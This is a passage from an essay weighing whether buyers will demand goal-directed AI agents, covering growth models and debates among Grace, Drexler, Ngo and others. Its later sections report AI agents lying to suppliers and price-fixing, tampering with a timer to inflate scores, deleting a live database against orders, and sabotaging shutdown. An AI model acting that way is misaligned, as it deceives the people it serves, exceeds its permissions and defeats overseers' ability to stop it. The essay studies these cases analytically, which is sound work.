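The model also assumes alignment is solved, meaning agents reliably do what people want and cause no large-scale harm. It leaves out problems caused by the transition, such as unemployment and political backlash, and sets no explicit limit on electricity. Sytsma presents the result as an upper bound on the benefits, to be weighed against risks the model doesn't include.

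### Estimates from other models

Predicted growth can be much slower when a model assumes bottlenecks instead of perfect substitution. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) treats tasks as "weak links", so the scarcest task limits total output. An online shop whose AI answers every customer instantly still can't sell more lamps than it can deliver. In the paper's model, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if automation continues its historical pattern. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite, but not until around 2060. These figures are preliminary, and other assumptions give faster growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

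Most economists don't expect anything like Agent World soon. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, they predict that American GDP will stay close to its historical trend until 2030, and they give a scenario of exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance.

Two other models compare assistance with automation more directly. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) describes firms in which less knowledgeable people do routine work and take difficult problems to experts. It compares autonomous AI, which can do the work itself, with AI that can only help people solve problems. Total output is higher with autonomous AI, as in the RAND model. But the least knowledgeable people gain more from AI that can only assist, because it helps them without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable gain more from autonomous AI, since it can do routine work for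 them. The paper gives no growth rate, but it shows that a rule keeping AI in an advisory role could lower GDP and still benefit many workers.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, model the American economy until 2030. AI can either make a worker more productive at a task or do the task alone. The resulting gain in productivity is approximately:

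productivity gain ≈ 0.6 × m × d × g

Here 0.6 is labour's share of national income, m is the share of tasks that AI affects, d is the fraction of the work on those tasks that people or firms do with AI, and g is the cost saving on that work, measured in logarithms. In the paper's middle scenario, m is 0.30, d is 0.40 and g is 0.45, so the gain is about 3%. The saving in the model is the same whether or not AI does the work alone, so the amount of work it does alone doesn't affect this figure.

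Automation still adds to GDP, because it leads firms to invest in more computers and frees people for other jobs. The paper's full-employment equations can show by how much, if one changes only the share of AI use that is automated and keeps the middle scenario's other values:

| How people use AI | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Only to assist workers | About 5% higher | About 4% higher |
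| Only to replace them in tasks | About 10% higher | About 1% higher |

Assistance alone thus brings nearly half the GDP gain of full automation, and a larger rise in wages. In the RAND model, Tool World gets only a twentieth of Agent World's extra growth. The two models cover different periods and assume very different AI abilities, but much of the difference in their results comes from whether tools help ordinary workers as well as researchers. Korinek and colleagues don't test whether buyers would prefer automation, because in their model the technology determines which tasks AI can do alone.

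### Who would collect the gain

Under the break-even rule, a firm deciding whether to let AI act has little reason to consider national growth. If an AI doing research invents a better battery, the firm running the AI may profit from a patent, but much of the benefit goes to everyone who uses batteries, including shops that still have an employee approve every refund. Growth from new ideas therefore gives individual buyers only a weak reason to switch to agents.

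The gain from replacing workers is easier for a buyer to keep. A firm that replaces a $60,000 employee with an equally good $10,000 agent saves $50,000 a year, at least until competitors do the same and prices fall. The RAND model doesn't calculate what any firm would save, so it supports step 3 for a country as a whole but provides little evidence about the individual customers in the demand argument.

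Governments can take the total into account. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for its lower output until 2045. Sytsma calls this threshold relatively modest. It is lower for more cautious governments, because Agent World's results are so uncertain. In expected value, removing a 6% chance of a disaster that would cost 50 years' output is worth three years' output, which is above the threshold. If the growth gap continued after 2045, the threshold would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP.

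The same model gives governments a reason to hurry. In the median case, if agents can start copying themselves a year earlier, the gain is worth about 60% of a year's GDP. But a larger GDP may do little for most voters. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than without AI, capital income is 81% higher, and total labour income is only 0.5% higher. A government would have to tax and redistribute some of that capital income before most workers shared in it.

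The RAND model contains only one economy, so it leaves out rivalry between countries, which could make the pressure stronger. A country that kept to tools while others used agents might import their discoveries and lose less growth than in the model. It might also fall permanently behind, economically and militarily.

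## How much agency the demand calls for

The RAND model assumes that AI agents reliably do what people want. Step 5 of the demand argument assumes nearly the reverse, that the agents people buy will have the kind of world-directed objectives considered dangerous in safety arguments. Steps 1 to 4 could be true even if step 5 is false. Companies might want AI to issue refunds, write software and drive vans, but have no use for an AI that would gather money and computing power, or resist being switched off, to make sure it succeeded.

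### From thermostats to utility maximisers

The most alarming safety arguments concern utility maximisers. A utility function gives every possible state of the world a score, and a utility maximiser always takes the action it expects to produce the highest score. It therefore has a reason to control anything that could affect the score. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Making everything a red cube would satisfy both, but they become rivals if there is too little energy for both projects.

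Grace argues that many systems are directed at a goal without coming close to maximising it. A simple thermostat turns on the heating when a room falls below 68 degrees. A cleverer one might also open and close the windows. Much further along the same range, a system with the same target would renovate the house, buy research, influence the local culture and build a mining empire. No physical system can reach the far end, because always computing the best action is too hard. Grace calls everything short of that a pseudo-agent. People are pseudo-agents too, though she thinks they are close enough to maximisers to be alarming.

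A "weak" pseudo-agent makes a result more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. Grace's example is a robot that tidies a house by reflex. Its designers give it a huge number of rules, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway, and following them usually leaves the house tidy. Because the robot follows these rules without comparing plans, it would not lock the children out to keep the floor clean or redesign itself to tidy more effectively. Nobody could write enough rules by hand to run a company this way, but the example shows that a machine can produce a result fairly dependably without pursuing it by every available means.

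### The most profitable amount of agency

Buyers pay for agency because it saves them from working out how to reach their objective. But the safety arguments rest on the premise that it is hard to give a maximiser exactly the right goal. If so, its buyers will suffer from the errors too, and they should notice small failures well before a catastrophe. Grace concludes that the market will favour an amount of agency that achieves much of what the buyer wants without side effects bad enough to cancel the benefit.

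An invented online shop shows how this could work. It can buy one of three AI systems, each with more freedom than the last:

| What the AI may do | Yearly gain before mistakes | Cost of mistakes to the shop | Cost to other people | Net gain to the shop | Net gain to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer customers by fixed rules | $20,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $19,000 | $19,000 |
| Set prices and buy advertising within limits | $50,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $40,000 | $15,000 |
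| Anything that raises profit | $70,000 | $45,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | −$75,000 |

The shop buys the AI that works within limits, but society would be better off if the shop bought the one that follows fixed rules. Grace also expects the market to choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the side effects harm other people, but sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency. That could change as AI improves. If mistakes by the least restricted AI cost the shop less than $30,000, the shop would switch to it, even if the harm to others stayed the same.

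Grace adds that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways, though she calls this evidence minor and anecdotal. Chief executives are one obvious exception, since companies pay them large bonuses for finding ways to succeed that nobody else had thought of. But companies also constrain chief executives with boards, auditors and spending limits, and they hire far more people for rule-following jobs, such as cashier, than for jobs like chief executive.

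*Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* replies that pseudo-agents will be only the first generation. A highly intelligent system that can modify itself would keep removing its own inconsistencies until it found no more, and would then behave like a utility maximiser. Grace had already questioned whether such repairs must produce a utility maximiser. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences still run in a circle.

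The reply also depends on explosive self-modification. Buyers have their own reasons to avoid this, since a system that keeps rewriting itself is hard to test. *Cruxes* accepts that a slower transition, in which many pseudo-agents build the next ones, could go differently. The need for trust and reliability might then push developers towards less agency.

### Services with a budget and a deadline

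Drexler had reached a similar conclusion in 2019 by asking what people would use very advanced AI for, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient. He calls these services, and argues that essentially all practical tasks are, or can be, limited in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and a more intelligent version wouldn't need a broader goal. If it spent time planning to acquire more computers, it would translate more slowly and cost more to run, so ordinary pressure for efficiency would tend to remove such behaviour.

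For larger jobs, people could combine services. In aircraft design, for example, one system could turn the customer's wishes into a technical specification, others could propose and test designs, and the customer could choose among the results. Creating a new service is also a limited task, so Drexler thinks a growing collection of services could eventually do anything that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do. He concludes that AGI agents, meaning agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals, offer "no compelling value". An agent with a stable, limited task counts as a service. His argument is compatible with step 3 but opposes step 5.

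Drexler also argues that human control doesn't have to slow work down. People can take part in a process, guide it by setting aims and judging results, or monitor it for danger. Only taking part holds up the work. AI systems could improve training methods day and night while people decided what the research was for and watched where the computing power went. He makes this claim about basic AI research, not about products that act directly on the world. Human monitoring can also become minimal. At Anthropic, employees read only a tiny fraction of the records that automated monitors flag.

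Drexler expects leaders to keep the most important decisions. An AI that could make an excellent strategic decision could also present several excellent options, and choosing one of them needn't take long. He accepts that missile defence and high-frequency trading are different, because the decision itself has to be fast.

Drexler worries more about how competition affects advice. Suppose a plan would earn a client $100,000, and the client has a 50% chance of following it. An AI rewarded for the actual result has an expected score of $50,000, which it could raise to $90,000 by hiding the plan's risks until the client was 90% likely to agree. An AI rewarded for how well the plan would work *if* the client followed it scores $100,000 either way, so it gains nothing from manipulation. Developers can therefore build the safer adviser. But Drexler warns that if they compete for users, users may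 choose the most appealing advice even when it is harmful, so demand alone could give a bad objective to a tool with no power to act.

In 2023, Drexler compared his report with the language models that had appeared since. He had expected many specialised systems, but a single model could now translate, summarise and write code. He thought his picture still fitted, because people were using these general models for limited tasks. But he conceded that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that someone would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He observed that the same model could pursue a limited goal or propose plans for world conquest, depending on its instructions. The customer therefore decides much of what the model aims for.

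### A pizza company with wider and wider goals

McCluskey, who is sympathetic to Drexler, measures agency by how many areas of life a system's goals cover and how far ahead they reach, and much less by whether the system acts by itself. By this measure, a program that makes thousands of trades a minute can be less of an agent than an adviser that plans a company's next twenty years.

His imaginary pizza company shows how goals can widen through ordinary delegation. At first he tells the cooks to follow his recipe exactly. Once the company has thousands of employees, he no longer wants to specify whom they hire or what skills they learn. He wants them to understand his aims well enough to balance tasty food against healthy food themselves. But he would still strictly limit long-term development if he thought it might take more than a few per cent of the company's resources. That limit leaves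 him confident that the company won't rapidly improve itself beyond his control. As an investor, he drops the limit and simply rewards profit.

The owner never sets out to buy a dangerous agent. Each step saves him some attention, which is also why businesses buy AI, so the example supports step 5 better than Grace's cautious employers do. It also suggests a way to resist the drift. The owner could still cap development spending long after he had stopped checking individual decisions, and the buyer of an AI agent could similarly fix its budget, permissions and end date.

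### Intelligence without an agent inside

Carlsmith's automated chief executive plans strategically even though none of its separate parts needs to have the company's success as a goal. Splitting up the work also lets people do some of it. A lawyer, for example, could replace the system that judges legality and reject any plan that depended on fraud. But Carlsmith notes that if the person's decisions don't really constrain the whole system, it may make no difference whether a person or an AI makes them.

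Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, thinks that the most intelligent part of an AI system doesn't need agency. He accepts that agents are useful and that humans needn't always be involved, but he believes the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence is to train a very large model to make predictions from a fixed dataset. He compared such a model to a forklift and described a chatbot like GPT-3.5 as the forklift plus a light adapter. He said that 99.9% of the computing power had gone into the large model.

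If Barak is right, a developer doesn't have to choose between intelligence and a core without goals. But since GPT-3.5, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, has grown relative to the initial training to predict text. In July 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI announced that it had trained Grok 4 with both on the same scale. The size of the adapter is also a poor measure of danger, because a small adapter can direct a much larger core, as a driver steers a much heavier forklift.

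### When the parts become an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed these ideas with Drexler and remained sceptical. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019), he argues that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and that weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He also expects businesses to remove the people who connect the services. If a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep them. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an instruction to "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

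Drexler's approach also requires each service to have a specific, known task. Ngo thinks it would be "very uncompetitive" to insist that people understand what every part does and how the parts communicate. Researchers had already found that training a whole system at once often worked better than building it from separate parts that people had designed. Some work is also difficult to divide. While writing his essay, Ngo had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas while another wrote about them. A service that coordinated the others would need broad knowledge and the ability to plan far ahead, so the danger might shift to that service.

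McCluskey replies that comprehensible parts can be an advantage because programmers find them easier to debug and build on. But he isn't willing to bet that this advantage will keep human-controlled services competitive. Both men were partly right. Today's leading models are large networks whose inner workings nobody planned, as Ngo expected. But the products built from them often pass human-readable instructions, files and code between several AI systems. Buyers who need to know what went wrong have a commercial reason to insist on such records.

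Soares dismissed much of Grace's argument, tweeting that "narrow non-optimizers can exist but won't matter." The remark makes most sense for very difficult goals. A limited agent can drive across a city because engineers already know roughly how to do it. But to reliably cure a disease that no researcher has been able to cure, a system would have to find new methods, and some of those would involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition can also make an easy goal harder. An AI that places advertisements well may win one election, but by the next one the other party will have an equally good AI.

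If Soares is right, 99% of the market could consist of safe, limited agents and the remaining 1% could still cause a disaster, so what most buyers want would offer little reassurance. The demand argument would also matter less, because a few ambitious governments or laboratories could build the dangerous agents even if ordinary customers never asked for them.

Difficult goals may not need a single ambitious agent. Drexler would divide cancer research into smaller tasks, with people overseeing the work. McCluskey guesses that checking these tasks might delay a cure by hours to months, and expects most people to accept the wait. A drug company racing a rival to a patent might be unwilling to wait that long.

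### Asking for as much profit as possible

Some buyers do want an outcome with no upper limit. However much a company has earned, its shareholders would like it to earn more. An AI told to maximise profit is never finished, and nearly anything that brings in money counts as progress. Drexler, who thinks most tasks are naturally limited, accepts that money-maximisers are a particularly difficult case. He imagines an AI with internet access that aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. It could bet that a company's share price would fall, then spread false news or crash a power grid to make sure it did.

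But a buyer who wants unlimited profit doesn't have to order an AI to pursue it without limits. Shareholders have always wanted as much money as possible, and they still give managers budgets and auditors. A shop can tell an AI to raise this month's profit by changing prices up to 10%. That objective is world-directed, but it ends in a month and allows only one kind of action. Grace observes that a player who cares only about her current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time building up resources to play better chess later. Similarly, an agent with a Friday deadline would gain little from power it couldn't use until next year.

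A limited target is a weaker protection than a limited time or a short list of permitted actions. An AI told to turn $100,000 into $1,000,000 could stop once it reached that amount, but fraud might be the fastest way to get there. A seller could also accidentally undo a time limit by training its pricing AI on whether clients renewed their contracts. That would reward the AI for looking beyond the current month, even if every instruction covered only that month.

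### Whether agents keep to their task

Early agents often pursued open-ended goals weakly. In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost and let customers talk it into discounts. It behaved much more like one of Grace's pseudo-agents than like a profit-maximiser.

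A later model did better in ways its customers would have disliked. In February 2026 Andon Labs, which had helped Anthropic set up the shop, tested Claude Opus 4.6 in a simulated vending-machine business and told it to do whatever it took to have as much money as possible after a year. Claude beat every earlier model. It also promised a customer a refund but never paid it, lied to suppliers and agreed on prices with competitors. Andon Labs saw signs that Claude knew it was in a simulation, so Claude might have treated real customers better. Still, the two tests suggest that the shopkeeper of 2025 lacked skill more than ambition. Opus 4.6 stayed within its assigned task and the problem was the buyer's instruction, so this test is the clearest support for step 5.

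Agents also do things that nobody asked for. In June 2025 the evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI's model o3 had cheated in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. For example, when asked to make a program faster, it tampered with the timer. It cheated in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set of tasks, perhaps because it couldn't see how METR calculated the score on those tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched what users wanted, it answered no every time. Demand discourages this behaviour, as it does the shortcuts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took.

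A month later, a coding agent sold by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, although he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Replit apologised and separated its customers' live databases from the ones used for testing. It also promised a mode in which the AI would only discuss and plan, making it a tool rather than an agent.

Even a small task can give an AI a reason to avoid being switched off. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave models some simple mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7. Researchers at Google DeepMind made the instruction clearer by stating that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and the sabotage disappeared. Palisade later found that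 some newer models interfered despite explicit instructions. So although deadlines and small budgets reduce the value of seizing power, they don't remove the incentive to finish the job, and a buyer also has to make stopping on request part of that job.

Progress since then hasn't reliably solved these problems, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. Some of the failures come from how developers train models, and buyers would pay to avoid them. But a buyer can't easily choose an obedient agent if every available model sometimes exceeds its instructions, or if the failures are too rare to appear in a trial.

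### The agents that buyers favour

Demand most clearly favours agents that act without approval on a defined job that has a budget, restricted access and an end point. It also favours agents that understand business and politics well, since a company can't delegate a negotiation to an AI that doesn't know what the other side wants. Such an agent could do great harm if it had the wrong objective, but the buyer has no reason to want it to keep its objective after the negotiation ends.

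Support for broader goals is weaker and comes mainly from owners who have more to oversee than they can manage, like McCluskey with his thousands of employees. They may accept an agent that runs a whole department for years, because defining each job separately would take up the time they hoped to save. Very few buyers benefit from an agent that resists correction or exceeds its permissions. The exceptions are buyers who expect others to bear the damage, or who fear that a rival will win by taking the same risk.

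If developers find that they have to give their systems broad goals in order to compete, McCluskey would take it as evidence that the risk is high and that something is wrong with Drexler's picture. To see whether this is happening, we would have to look at the instructions customers give their agents, and at whether the customers who set the fewest limits take business from the rest. Sales figures aren't enough, because they count both agents that book flights and agents that run airlines.
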